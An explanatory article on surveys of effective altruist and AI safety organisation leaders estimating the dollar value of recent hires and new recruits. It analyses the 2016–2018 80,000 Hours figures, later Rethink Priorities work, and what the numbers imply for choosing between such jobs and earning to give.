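# Surveys of effective altruist and AI safety employers on the value of marginal hires

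## What the surveys tried to measure

Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to use evidence and reason to benefit others as much as they can. Its members have founded charities, research institutes and grant-making bodies, several of which work on the safety of advanced AI. Since 2016 the leaders of these organisations have answered a series of surveys about staff and money. In the best-known questions, they estimated the dollar value of a hire, for example by stating how large a donation would make up for losing that person or for having to take their second choice instead. Many readers used the answers to judge whether an able person does more good by working for such an organisation or by donating to it.

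### Who asked and who answered

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, ran the early surveys. Its *Working at effective altruist organisations* defines the employers as nonprofits run by people who identify as members of the effective altruism movement and who use evidence and reason to decide how their organisation can do the most good. They include GiveWell, which looks for the most cost-effective charities; Open Philanthropy, which advises the multibillion-dollar foundation Good Ventures on its grants; and the Centre for Effective Altruism, which builds the movement. The AI safety groups include the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and AI Impacts.

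80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017) aimed to survey at least one person at every organisation with full-time staff whose founders identified strongly with effective altruism. The sample included two university centres that studied risks from AI among other dangers, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. 80,000 Hours' *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018) added one respondent each from DeepMind, OpenAI and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Both surveys covered a small group of organisations near the movement's centre and did not include the Against Malaria Foundation, to which many effective altruists donate.

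In 2024 the research organisation Rethink Priorities took over the work, together with the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours. It asked new questions of attendees at the Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting for leaders of the movement's core organisations, and sent a shortened version of the survey to other employers.

80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism, which ran the surveys, hire from the same pool of people as the employers they surveyed, and their own staff were among the respondents in 2017 and 2018. For this reason, 80,000 Hours tells readers of its guide to these jobs to treat its views with some skepticism.

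### The job or the donation

Earning to give means taking a better-paid job than one otherwise would and donating much of the extra income. The basic case for it, according to 80,000 Hours' *Earning to give*, is that someone better suited to a high-earning job than to, say, pandemic prevention might do more to prevent pandemics by funding that work.

A second argument concerned replaceability. A surgeon who performs a hundred life-saving operations seems to save a hundred lives, but if she had not taken the job, another surgeon probably would have, so her real contribution is smaller. Donations look less replaceable, because very few people give away a third of their income and the money would almost certainly not have been given otherwise. 80,000 Hours made this argument in its early years, but its *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) withdrew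 part of it. The surgeon example shows that a worker's true impact is smaller than it appears, but not how much smaller. An employer may find nobody else at the same salary, or the best candidate may be far better than the next. 80,000 Hours apologised for perhaps discouraging people from taking jobs at high-impact organisations, and suggested that candidates ask a prospective employer what it would do if it couldn't hire them.

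Later in 2015, 80,000 Hours' *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* called a cause talent-constrained if one more paid worker with a certain skill would produce much more progress than a donation equal to that worker's salary, and funding-constrained if it mainly lacked money. To tell which applied, the article proposed asking leaders how they would trade extra funding against potential hires. 80,000 Hours had already asked four professors of biomedical research how much annual funding each would trade for an especially good researcher.

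In August 2016, 80,000 Hours asked 16 organisations in the movement what sum in donations would leave them indifferent "between hiring and not hiring" the last person they had taken on. *What skills are effective altruist organisations short of?* (2017) reproduces the question. 80,000 Hours concluded from the average answer that a person of similar skill should earn to give if they could donate more than that over the few years they would have spent in the job. The question did not say whether the donation would come once or every year, so 80,000 Hours later had to report a range. The range ran from a quarter of the original amounts to the full amounts, on the assumption that people in their late twenties stay in a job for about four years.

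### Indifference prices

Nearly all the later questions ask for an indifference price, the sum of money that a respondent would value as much as the hire. She would give up the hire for a larger sum but not for a smaller one.

An indifference price is the amount of money an employer would want before it agreed to do without a hire, and it can be much higher than the hire's salary. A researcher may happily work for $90,000 a year at an institute that would want several times as much to give her up. The price rises if her work becomes more valuable, but it also rises if extra money becomes less useful to the institute, as it does when donors already supply all the institute can spend, so it isn't a pure measure of how good she is.

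The answers also depend on whether an employer is losing or gaining someone, because people tend to value losses and gains differently. Most of these questions offer compensation for a loss. A director who would demand $500,000 to give up a colleague might well refuse to spend that much to hire one. 80,000 Hours warned in 2018 that respondents would have given different answers if the money had had to come from their existing budgets.

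The answers were also hard to summarise because they differed enormously. Suppose five directors name prices of $100,000, $200,000, $300,000, $400,000 and $9 million. The median, the answer in the middle, is $300,000, but the mean is $2 million, far more than four of the five named. If the last director had said $900,000 instead, the mean would have dropped to $380,000 and the median would not have moved. In 2017, 80,000 Hours published its means with and without one outlying answer, next to the median. Rethink Priorities emphasised means, arguing that they better capture the total value of hires and the expected value of efforts to find more of them, while conceding that they can far exceed the value of a typical hire. Using the mean is fair for a funder who wants to support recruitment across the whole movement, but an applicant with one offer learns more from the median, and even more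 from the employer making the offer.

### What a hire adds

A rational answer to any of these questions depends on what the hire contributes after costs. 80,000 Hours' *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* sets this out as a sum, which it calls the value-add:

value-add = extra impact − salary − managers' time − other costs of hiring

The extra impact is the difference between what the organisation achieves with the new employee and what it would have achieved had it never tried to hire anyone. Managers' time, including time spent on hiring, counts as a loss equal to the value of what they would otherwise have done with it. Some other losses are harder to value, such as a newcomer's effect on the organisation's culture.

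An 80,000 Hours staff member gave an example in the comments on *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value*, a post on the movement's online forum. A new employee could raise $1 million in donations, but is paid $100,000 and takes up management time that could have raised $800,000. The employer should therefore ask for $100,000 in compensation if that person disappears, and a director who says $1 million has left out the costs. The staff member expected that most respondents had meant to subtract them, but a commenter with recruiting experience, who had discussed such figures with leaders in the movement, was sceptical.

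Even a correct value-add overstates what one particular person contributes if somebody else stood ready to do the job. The somebody else is the runner-up, the candidate who would have been hired if the preferred one had not applied or had declined. In that case a second subtraction is needed:

contribution of this hire = value-add of this hire − value-add of the runner-up

The gap in ability between the best two applicants may be small or large, however many people apply. 80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019) describes simulations of applicant pools of different sizes. When ability followed a normal distribution, as height roughly does, the gap shrank as more people applied. When it followed a log-normal distribution, with a long tail of exceptional people, the gap could widen.

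### Four prices for one hire

Over the years the surveyors have asked for four different indifference prices.

The removal value, from 2017 and 2018, is the price of a recent hire being unavailable to anyone for three years. The runner-up gap, from 2024, is the price of hiring the second choice instead of the first. The vacancy value, also from 2024, is the price of leaving the role unfilled. The recruit value is the price, to a funder or to the whole community, of one more capable person joining the community. In 2018, 80,000 Hours asked how much Open Philanthropy should pay for such a person. In 2024, Rethink Priorities asked how much money the whole community would need in place of that person.

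An invented example shows how much the four quantities can differ. An AI safety institute's first choice for a research post is a candidate called Mara. The director expects her work to be worth $400,000 a year, meaning the institute would need $400,000 in donations to achieve as much another way. She will cost $100,000 in salary, $60,000 in managers' time and $20,000 in other expenses, which leaves a value-add of $220,000 a year. The runner-up would cost the same and produce work worth $340,000, for a value-add of $160,000. (The runner-up's work is worth 15% less than Mara's, but the value-add is 27% lower because the costs are the same.) The institute plans three years ahead, so its runner-up gap is three times $60,000, or $180,000, and its vacancy value is three times $220,000, or $660,000.

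A year later, Mara is better at the job than anyone could have known at the interview. Her work is now worth $500,000 a year and she needs only $30,000 of her managers' time, so her value-add has risen to $350,000. A surveyor asks the director how much money would make up for Mara doing no work, for the institute or anyone else, over the next three years. The director assumes the post would stay empty and multiplies her value-add by three.

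Meanwhile, a large funder is deciding how much to pay for a recruit who has the prospects Mara had when she applied and would otherwise have made a career in an unrelated field. Such a person might work in the field for fifteen years, in increasingly senior posts, with an average value-add of $250,000 a year. For simplicity, a dollar is assumed to do as much good whether the funder or the institute has it.

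| Quantity | What the money replaces | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Runner-up gap | Mara in the post instead of the runner-up | $180,000 |
| Vacancy value | Mara in the post instead of nobody | $660,000 |
| Removal value | Three years of work from Mara, now that she has proved herself | $1,050,000 |
| Recruit value | A whole career in the field from someone with Mara's prospects | $3,750,000 |

The last price is about twenty times the first, and nobody has made a mistake.

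Suppose that, on the day of the offer, Mara could instead take a job in finance and donate $100,000 a year to the institute, or $300,000 over three years. If the institute would otherwise hire the runner-up, her donations are worth more to it than her labour, which is worth $180,000. If it would leave the post empty, her labour is worth $660,000 and she should take the institute's job. If she thinks the two equally likely, her labour is worth the average, $420,000, which is still more than her donations. Whatever the runner-up would go on to do elsewhere also counts, and would favour the institute's job further. The removal value of $1,050,000 is irrelevant to her decision because it is measured later, when the director knows things about her that nobody knows on the day of the offer.

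The well-known figures from 2017 and 2018 are removal values. The 2017 question was about a recent hire "not having been available for you or anyone to hire" for a further three years, and the 2018 question was about a recent hire having to stop work for the same period. Neither question included a runner-up or specified whether the employer could fill the gap. A director who assumed a quick replacement would have given roughly the runner-up gap plus the cost of another search. One who assumed the position would stay empty would have given the full value-add. When Rethink Priorities compared its own results with the older figures, it treated the older ones as not adjusted for replaceability.

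Many readers have nonetheless treated the survey figures as runner-up gaps, meaning the difference in value between a hire and the next-best candidate. A forum post, *Replaceability concerns and possible responses*, lists the high values that leaders reported as one reason some people do not worry about being replaceable, and quotes the 2018 removal question as evidence. 80,000 Hours had encouraged this reading. Its 2017 report told applicants that an employer would not pay much extra for someone only marginally better than the next candidate. That is true of a runner-up gap, but need not be true of the price 80,000 Hours had asked for. Its guide to jobs in the movement answered the question "won't I be replaceable?" partly with the 2016 figures, which compare a hire with no hire. 80,000 Hours later wrote that the removal values are most relevant to people already in these jobs who are considering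 leaving to earn to give to the same employer.

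## The 2017 and 2018 surveys: the price of losing a recent hire for three years

The most widely quoted prices come from two surveys that 80,000 Hours gave in August 2017 and June 2018 to people at the EA Leaders Forum, a meeting in Oakland, California, for those who run the movement's organisations. Both times, 80,000 Hours also emailed people who had not attended, to cover more organisations. Among other things, respondents put a price on losing a typical recent hire for three years, with separate answers for senior and junior hires.

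### The respondents

In 2017, 80,000 Hours approached 44 people, and 38 (86%) filled in the survey. In 2018, 37 of 55 (about two-thirds) did so. Only 24 people put a price on a senior hire in 2017 and 27 in 2018, roughly half of those approached each year. Some people had no employer to answer for, such as the three independent researchers and two major donors in the 2017 sample.

Eight respondents in each year came from organisations that worked on advanced AI or its risks. In 2017, three came from the Future of Humanity Institute, two from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and one each from AI Impacts, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and DeepMind. The 2017 report's main list omits DeepMind, but its appendix includes it. 80,000 Hours kept the DeepMind respondent's answers because that person had recently left one of the other organisations. In 2018, the Future of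 Humanity Institute had two respondents and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had one, while OpenAI and the Center for Human-Compatible AI joined with one each. Open Philanthropy had the most respondents of any employer in both years, with five in 2017 and four in 2018. 80,000 Hours reported the prices by seniority, not by field, so there is no separate price for an AI safety hire.

When 80,000 Hours announced the 2017 results on the movement's forum, one of the respondents objected to the choice of organisations. By this person's count, about 14 respondents came from groups that served the movement itself and 12.5 from groups concerned with the far future, compared with three from poverty groups and 1.5 from animal welfare groups. The critic argued that the Against Malaria Foundation and the Good Food Institute had as strong a case for inclusion as the Machine Intelligence Research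 Institute. The surveyor replied that he had looked for organisations that helped found the movement, or whose founders or current leaders identified strongly with it. The dispute was mainly about which causes deserve money, but it also bears on the prices, because a charity that could spend every extra dollar on malaria nets might have asked for far less money in place of a recent hire.

80,000 Hours later wrote that its impression was that most answers came after "just a couple of minutes of reflection". In 2017, many people gave 1/x where they meant x on one of the trickier questions, another sign of haste. Some leaders had no doubt thought about the value of their staff for years before the survey. But by 2018 many had probably also seen the previous year's results, which 80,000 Hours warned might have influenced their answers.

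### A late arrival and a sudden stop

In 2017, 80,000 Hours asked how much money would have made up for a typical recent hire becoming "available for you or anyone to hire" three years later than they did. In 2018, it instead asked how much would make up for such a person having to "stop working for you or anyone" for the next three years.

Under the 2017 wording, someone who joined an institute in January 2017 would not have become available until January 2020. The institute would have missed her first months, when she was still learning the job, and put off the expense of training her. It would also have known from the outset that she was unavailable, while other applicants were still waiting for an answer.

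In the 2018 version of the question, a trained employee stops working today. The employer has already paid to find and train her, and the applicants it turned down have probably found other jobs.

For the same person, the second loss is usually larger. Mara, the invented researcher from the earlier example, was expected to add $220,000 a year when she applied and $350,000 a year once she had proved herself. Suppose she adds $220,000 in her first year and $350,000 in each later year. If she arrives three years late, her employer loses about $920,000, leaving aside any effect on later years. If she stops work for three years after her first year, it loses $1,050,000. The change of wording should therefore have raised the prices a little, by 14% in this example.

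Both versions include the words "or anyone", so a director can't assume that the lost colleague would do equally useful work at another organisation. The world loses three years of that person's work, but the compensation goes to the respondent's own organisation. A director who thinks mainly about her own budget could therefore answer quite differently from one who thinks about the world.

80,000 Hours' summary of the 2018 findings described what organisations would give up to have the right person available three years earlier. That description fits the 2017 survey question rather than the 2018 one.

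Both questions asked for an ex post judgement, made after a hire has proved themselves, whereas an applicant needs an ex ante one, made before anyone knows how they will turn out. The question's writer defended the choice in the comments on *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value on*. He had worried that if he asked leaders how highly they rated someone at the time of hiring, they would report what they thought now. Asking about the next hire seemed no easier, because nobody could say how well the next search would go. In retrospect he thought his framing was "probably a mistake", since the two judgements differed by much more than most readers realised.

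### The prices

The table gives both years' results as 80,000 Hours published them in 2018. A tenth of respondents named a price below the 10th percentile, and another tenth named one above the 90th.

| Hire and year | Respondents | 10th percentile | Median | Mean | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior, 2017 | 24 | $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $8,200,000 | $19,000,000 |
| Senior, 2018 | 27 | $380,000 | $3,000,000 | $7,400,000 | $20,000,000 |
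| Junior, 2017 | 23 | $30,000 | $250,000 | $1,300,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Junior, 2018 | 26 | $60,000 | $450,000 | $1,050,000 | $3,210,000 |

The typical junior roles were research assistant, events organiser, administrator and web developer. The typical senior roles were director of operations, director of research, and chief executive or founder. A founder is an unusual example of a recent hire. A small charity may not survive losing its founder for three years, so a respondent with a founder in mind could name a price close to the value of the whole organisation.

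A few respondents' answers account for most of the means. In its original 2017 report, 80,000 Hours gave the mean price of a senior hire as $7.6 million, or $3.6 million without one outlier. The 24 answers therefore totaled about $182 million, and the 23 without the outlier about $83 million, so the outlier must have been close to $100 million. 80,000 Hours checked that answer and reported that it was not an error.

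A few high answers also pulled up the mean price of a junior hire in 2017, which exceeds the 90th percentile. Twelve of the 23 respondents answered $250,000 or less, and about eight more answered at most $1 million. Those twenty answers add up to at most $11 million. A mean of $1.3 million requires a total of roughly $30 million, so the three highest answers must have added up to about $19 million or more. 80,000 Hours argued at the time that a few answers had not skewed the results, because there were many high ones, but this is true of the medians and not the means.

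High answers were more common in 2018. Nine of the 27 people who priced a senior hire named $10 million or more, and seven of the 26 who priced a junior hire named $1 million or more. The nine account for at least $120 million of the roughly $200 million that all 27 named together, so the high mean came from a third of the respondents rather than from one person.

In 2017, 80,000 Hours also calculated means weighted by each organisation's budget. An employer with 20% of the combined budget got 20% of the weight, and if two of its staff answered, each got 10%. Weighting raised the mean price of a senior hire from $7.6 million to $12.8 million and that of a junior hire from $1.2 million to $1.8 million. Without the outlier, an answer near $100 million, the weighted senior mean was $4.1 million. That answer must therefore have had about 9% of the weight, twice an equal share, so the person who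 gave it probably worked for one of the larger employers.

80,000 Hours dropped the weighting in 2018 because it took a lot of time and had made little difference the year before. It may have made little difference to the survey as a whole, but the weighted mean for junior hires in 2017 was one and a half times the unweighted mean.

The means for the 2017 survey are higher in the 2018 table than in the original report, although the medians are the same. The senior mean rose from $7.6 million to $8.2 million, and the junior mean from $1.2 million to $1.3 million. Dividing the same totals by two fewer respondents would produce almost exactly these increases, so the most likely explanation is that 80,000 Hours changed which respondents it counted.

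### How similar were the two years?

80,000 Hours described the 2018 prices as "very similar" to those of 2017, and wrote that the stability of the survey's results gave it more confidence in the earlier ones. But the median price tripled for a senior hire and rose by 80% for a junior one, while the mean fell by about 10% for senior hires and 19% for junior ones.

Whether the mean for senior hires rose or fell between 2017 and 2018 depends on one outlier in the 2017 survey. The mean fell from $8.2 million to $7.4 million if that respondent is included, but rose from $3.6 million to $7.4 million if not.

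It would be just as rash to conclude that leaders had come to value their senior staff three times as much. Suppose that in 2017 thirteen people had named $1 million and eleven had named $3 million, for a median of $1 million. If they all gave the same answers the next year and three newcomers named $3 million, fourteen of the 27 answers would be $3 million, and the median would triple without anyone changing their mind. The real answers were much more varied, but people like round numbers, and a median can easily jump from one to the next.

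Treating the 27 people who priced a senior hire in 2018 as a random sample from a much larger group of similar leaders gives a rough idea of the uncertainty. Each person is equally likely to be above or below the larger group's median, and 27 coin tosses produce eight heads or fewer only about 2.6% of the time. The larger group's median therefore lies between the ninth-lowest and ninth-highest answers with about 95% confidence. Nine people named $10 million or more, so the upper end of this range is at least $10 million. The lower end is between $380,000 and $3 million, so the range could well include the 2017 median of $1 million.

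The respondents were not a random sample, because 80,000 Hours was trying to reach every organisation of a certain kind. The more of the relevant people it reached, the less the result depended on chance. The answers from the two years are also not independent. Counting DeepMind, 16 of the 17 organisations named in 2017 took part again in 2018, and some of the same people answered both times. A director who overestimates her colleague's value one summer will probably do so again the next, so asking her twice can show that her view is stable but not that it is right.

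Matching each person's answers from the two surveys would separate people who had changed their minds from those who had joined or dropped out. But 80,000 Hours did not release individual responses because most respondents had asked for anonymity.

The median price of a senior hire was four times that of a junior one in 2017 and nearly seven times in 2018. Respondents disagreed widely in both years, with the 90th percentile answer between 33 and 54 times the 10th for both junior and senior hires.

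### Prices, salaries and donations per year

The prices cover three years, so it helps to divide them by three before comparing them with anything else.

| Hire and year | Median price for three years | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Senior, 2017 | $1,000,000 | $333,000 |
| Senior, 2018 | $3,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Junior, 2017 | $250,000 | $83,000 |
| Junior, 2018 | $450,000 | $150,000 |

This slightly understates what a donor would have to give each year, because respondents were to imagine getting all the money at once. The median respondent in 2017 valued $100 now as much as $114 a year later. At that rate, $1 million today is worth three yearly payments of about $378,000, starting immediately.

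According to 80,000 Hours, entry-level jobs at the most competitive of these organisations paid roughly $50,000 to $80,000 in expensive American cities, and senior staff in the United States earned $60,000 to $180,000. A careful respondent would have subtracted the salary before naming a price. If respondents did this, the 2017 median implies that a junior employee was worth $83,000 a year more than her salary. This is unsurprising, since few employers would keep somebody whose work was worth no more than her wages. The 2018 price for a senior hire is more surprising, because it implies a benefit of about $1 million a year beyond a salary of at most $180,000.

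Few members of the movement donated sums this large. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2018*, 1,891 people who identified as effective altruists reported what they had donated in 2017. Giving $10,000 put a donor in the top tenth, and being in the top hundredth required more than $75,000. Only 0.7% had given more than $100,000. By the employers' median answers, an ordinary junior hire was worth more to her employer than almost any of these people's 2017 donations would have been.

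That comparison makes the jobs look somewhat better than it should. Students made up 45% of Rethink Priorities' sample, and many others had chosen their work for reasons other than pay. Someone able to direct research at an institute might earn and donate much more than the average member if she tried.

A better comparison is with people who earn to give. In the summer of 2016, 80,000 Hours surveyed 22 such donors who had reached $50,000 a year in donations or seemed likely to within five years. Together they gave $5.6 million a year, an average of about $255,000 each. A donor who gave that much would outweigh a junior hire at the median price in either year's survey, but not a senior one. The typical donor in the group probably gave less, since three respondents had a large effect on the estimates.

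The 2016 survey of employers had given similar figures. 80,000 Hours reported a median of $77,000 to $307,000 a year for the most recent hire, a wide range because that year's question was ambiguous. It concluded that earning to give could compete with these jobs for anyone able to donate more than $100,000 a year, though for someone who was an especially good fit at one of the larger organisations, taking the job might be better than donating even $1 million a year. It also admitted that employers had a reason to exaggerate, because high figures attract applicants.

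### Twice the money or twice the applicants

To check the 2017 prices, 80,000 Hours asked the leaders to imagine that, over the next three years, either their organisation's funding or its quality-adjusted pool of applicants doubled. For each case, they estimated how much more good the organisation would do than if nothing had changed. Eighteen people answered.

| | Extra good from twice the funding | Extra good from twice the applicant pool |
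|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 4% | 22% |
| Median | 28% | 40% |
| Mean | 36% | 48% |
| Mean weighted by budget | 28% | 49% |
| 90th percentile | 71% | 86% |

80,000 Hours took this as evidence that the organisations lacked people more than money, which matched how the leaders rated their own constraints. The answers do point that way, more strongly at the larger organisations, but the gap is modest compared with the prices. By the median answers, doubling the applicant pool does less than 1.5 times as much good as doubling the budget. The question about applicants was also vague, and 80,000 Hours acknowledged that people may have had very different ideas of what doubling the pool in this way would mean.

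The answers about funding allow a further check that 80,000 Hours did not make. For a hypothetical organisation that spends $1 million a year, doubling its funding for three years means an extra $3 million, which by the median answer would let it do 28% more good. If every extra dollar helped equally, $1 million would buy an improvement of a little over 9%, or somewhat more if the first extra dollars helped more than the last. A director who asks for $1 million to give up a senior colleague therefore implies that this colleague raises the organisation's output by about that much after costs, which is quite believable in a team of ten.

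At the same organisation, $10 million would be more than three times the extra money that doubled the budget, so at the same rate of exchange the colleague would have to raise output by about 90%. That might be true of a founder but is hard to believe of an ordinary director of operations. If the organisation spent $10 million a year, the same price would again imply an increase of only about 9%. So the nine answers of $10 million or more in 2018 could be sensible or absurd, depending on the respondent's organisation and the hire they had in mind.

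Organisations also varied a great deal in how they valued money relative to staff. A tenth of the respondents thought that doubling their funding would help by no more than about 4%, so they would need an enormous sum to make up for losing even an average employee.

### From the prices to career advice

80,000 Hours concluded from the first survey that, if the organisations were among the best places to donate and the answers were right, many of their staff were having much more impact than they could have had by earning to give. It said the same was most likely to be true of readers with a job offer if the job was senior, they suited it very well and needed little training, and the employer was among the most short-staffed, which tended to be the larger ones. Readers unsure whether they were a good fit would find "huge value in finding out", and such a job was likely to be the best option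 for those who were.

The prices support this claim fairly well for people already in senior posts, few of whom could have donated $333,000 a year. The support is weaker for junior staff, whose median price in 2017 came to $83,000 a year, which a successful programmer or banker might be able to give. It is weaker still for applicants. One reason, which 80,000 Hours itself gave, is that recent hires had already been through selection and some training, so the prices overstated what a new person would be worth unless she could start working at full speed at once.

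The 2018 report repeated most of this advice but hedged it more. 80,000 Hours added that donating to another organisation with a greater need for money might be better still, and that the jobs were not right for most people. It had little confidence in the prices and advised readers not to change their minds much because of them. In support of the prices, it pointed out that respondents had consistently given high answers and that people had widely discussed and largely accepted the earlier figures. That acceptance is not independent evidence that the figures were right, because readers of the 2017 report had almost nothing to compare them with.

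On 12 October 2018, 80,000 Hours edited the report to make its conclusions clearer. That month, it also warned in *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value on* that the numbers were most relevant to someone choosing between a job offer and the alternatives. It later added that they would be too high even for that person, because the employer would still have to do much of the work of training her and learning to trust her.

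80,000 Hours' *Think twice before talking about 'talent gaps'*, published in November, lists nine misconceptions, one of which is that an organisation that would pay a lot to keep its recent hires must want above all to hire more people. It also gives "talent constrained" a narrower meaning, under which an organisation is talent-constrained if a person who could get a reasonably important job there would typically contribute more to it by taking the job than by earning to give. A high removal value does not establish this, since it applies to someone who has already proved herself. In April 2019, 80,000 Hours put a notice at the top of both survey reports warning that they could mislead anyone who read them without these clarifications.

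By May 2019, 80,000 Hours thought mistakes had probably inflated the surveys' figures. It still took the surveys as evidence that leaders valued their recent hires very highly, plausibly more than a donation of $100,000 or more a year to the same organisation. But it no longer considered the exact figures a reliable guide for job seekers, funders or employers.

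## What a funder should pay for one more AI safety researcher: a second question from 2018

In the 2018 survey, 80,000 Hours also asked respondents to estimate how much Open Philanthropy, a funder, should "be willing to pay today to immediately add someone to the community", for five different people. 80,000 Hours wanted prices for some of its "priority paths", the careers it recommended most highly, especially where the employers could not answer for themselves. It had broken down the removal values only by seniority, so these are the survey's only prices for AI safety researchers in particular.

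### Five possible recruits

Two of the five were researchers who could get a job at a leading AI organisation. One would do technical safety research, which tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, at OpenAI, DeepMind or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The other would join a strategy team at OpenAI, DeepMind or the Future of Humanity Institute. A third person could become a senior security staffer working on AI in the US government, and a fourth could do policy research on biological catastrophes at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. The fifth was a capable student who worried about catastrophic risks, spoke good Chinese, had lived in China for two years and was about to start a master's degree in public policy there.

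| Recruit | 10th percentile | Median | Mean | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI technical safety researcher | $350,000 | $2,500,000 | $3,290,000 | $8,200,000 |
| US government AI security staffer | $450,000 | $2,500,000 | $11,830,000 | $21,500,000 |
| AI strategy researcher | $190,000 | $1,430,000 | $3,950,000 | $10,000,000 |
| China specialist | $70,000 | $1,000,000 | $2,130,000 | $5,900,000 |
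| Biosecurity policy researcher | $250,000 | $950,000 | $1,600,000 | $3,800,000 |

The table 80,000 Hours published has no label on the row for the government post. The other four rows name the other four roles in the same order as the question, and the unlabelled row is second, where the government post should be.

Only 18 of the survey's 37 respondents answered this question, fewer than answered any other. They disagreed most about the China specialist, for whom the 90th percentile answer is 84 times the 10th. This is understandable, since a student about to start a master's degree might end up in almost any job. For the technical safety researcher the ratio is 23, which is still very large.

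The mean price for the government staffer is nearly five times the median. If all 18 people priced that role, their answers added up to about $213 million, of which the lower nine contributed at most $22.5 million. The other nine therefore averaged at least $21 million. That is roughly the 90th percentile of the answers, so one or two people probably named far more. The mean for the technical safety researcher is only about a third above the median, so it depends much less on a few extreme answers.

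### How a recruit differs from a colleague

A recruit value covers a whole career that the community would not otherwise have had, wherever the person spends it, while a removal value covers three years of a known colleague's work. 80,000 Hours therefore expected the recruit values to be higher.

The runner-up also matters in a different way here. If the new researcher gets a job at DeepMind, the candidate she beats can take a safety job elsewhere, and the field gains one person. But if the number of safety jobs is fixed, the person last in line for one leaves the field, and the gain is only the difference in value between the new researcher and that person. The question described people "able to get" certain jobs and did not specify how many jobs there were, so respondents could have imagined either case.

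The question also did not say who would pay the recruit's salary. The government pays its own security staff, but a charity needs donations every year to pay a researcher. Ten years at $100,000 a year would come to $1 million, or 40% of the $2.5 million median. A respondent who expected Open Philanthropy to pay the salary as well should have named a lower price than one who expected the employer to find the money elsewhere.

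### What else the money would buy

The biggest difficulty is that a dollar figure is hard to interpret without knowing what the funder would otherwise do with the money. As 80,000 Hours pointed out, some respondents may have assumed that Open Philanthropy would cut that year's grants to effective altruist and long-term projects by the same amount. Others may have thought of Open Philanthropy's "last dollar", the least useful one it would ever spend, which might go to global health thirty years later.

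Answers to another question in the survey show how much this could matter. 80,000 Hours asked leaders to compare donations to four funds run by the community, and 27 answered. With the movement-building fund set at 100, the median rating was 167 for the Long-Term Future Fund and 5 for the Global Development Fund. By these ratings, a dollar given to the first did about 33 times as much good as a dollar to the second.

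Suppose two leaders agree that a certain researcher would do as much good as a $300,000 donation to the Long-Term Future Fund. One assumes that Open Philanthropy would otherwise make similar grants, and answers $300,000. The other assumes that it would otherwise pay for global development, and answers $10 million. Their prices differ by a factor of 33. The actual prices for an AI strategy researcher differed by a factor of 53 between the 10th and 90th percentiles, and nobody can tell how much of that spread came from disagreement about researchers.

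A surveyor can avoid the problem by naming the alternative use of the money. For its December 2018 *Annual Review*, 80,000 Hours asked donors and researchers how much it was worth, in donations to the Long-Term Future Fund, for someone to enter a fairly senior role several years sooner. The typical answer was $1 million to $3 million. These sums imply a higher value than the same sums would in the Open Philanthropy question, because respondents were valuing a few years rather than a career and comparing those years with a use of money that leaders in the movement rated highly.

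80,000 Hours had a stake in these answers because it was using them to estimate the value of its own career advice, and it warned that the method could overstate its impact. It had spent about $45,000 and 0.45 years of staff time for each career change of this size, or for an equivalent number of smaller ones. If one such change is worth $1 million, it returns 22 times the cash spent. But 80,000 Hours estimated that the median change brought in a year or more of work about as effective as that of its own staff, and a year is a little over twice the staff time it had used. A funder who looked only at the cash would think recruitment a much better bargain than one who also counted the recruiters' time.

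In 2019, 80,000 Hours drafted a question that would ask respondents to compare a job applicant with the best use of money they could think of. In the question, a genie offers either to create the applicant, who will go on to have a full career, or to distribute a sum of money among any organisations or people the respondent chooses. 80,000 Hours had not yet tried the question on anyone.

In *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking*, the blogger Scott Alexander later reported a median value of $125,000 for one extra AI safety researcher, a twentieth of the 2018 median. He had asked readers with experience in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, to compare one extra technical researcher from a training programme such as MATS with various goods, including $1 million in the hands of a smart grantmaker who shared their values. He kept 50 of the 61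 responses.

This does not show that researchers had lost 95% of their value, because Alexander's respondents were different people and knew that a good grantmaker would spend the money. They were also pricing an average graduate of a training programme, who might not have been able to get a job at OpenAI or DeepMind. The price can be far higher for a more capable person. Commenters worked out from Alexander's medians that a certain improvement in American AI policy was worth $8.1 million to a grantmaker and would take 93 typical policy people or about four and a third extraordinary ones to achieve. This makes a typical policy person worth about $87,000 and an extraordinary one about $1.9 million, which is not far below the 2018 median for a government security staffer. Alexander warned that the researcher's price came from a wide range of answers and recommended the results only as a very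 rough starting point.

### One good hire now or two later

80,000 Hours also wanted to know how urgently organisations needed people. It asked leaders to think of their last good hire, or one at an organisation they knew, and to imagine that two people of the same ability had appeared X years later instead. Leaders then gave the value of X at which they would be indifferent between the one earlier hire and the two later ones.

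The answer implies a discount rate, the percentage by which a hire today is worth more than an equally good hire in a year's time. If the rate is r, one hire today is worth (1 + r) hires next year and (1 + r)^X hires in X years. A leader who is indifferent between one now and two later therefore has

2 = (1 + r)^X, or r = 2^(1/X) − 1

r is 41% (√2 − 1) if X is two years and 300% (2² − 1) if X is six months.

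| 24 respondents | Yearly discount rate | Wait at which two hires equal one now |
|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 12% | 6 years |
| Median | 41% | 2 years |
| 90th percentile | 169% | 0.7 years |

Three people answered six months. The median discount rate for donations in the same survey was 16%, which halves the value of a sum in about 4.7 years. The typical leader would therefore wait more than four years for twice the money but only two years for twice the people.

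Taken literally, the median rate would mean that someone who put off a job for two years to get more training would have to become twice as productive to make up for the delay. 80,000 Hours cautioned strongly against using the results in this way. It called the rates "astonishingly high", described the question as somewhat confusing and doubted that respondents had thought their answers through in the time they had.

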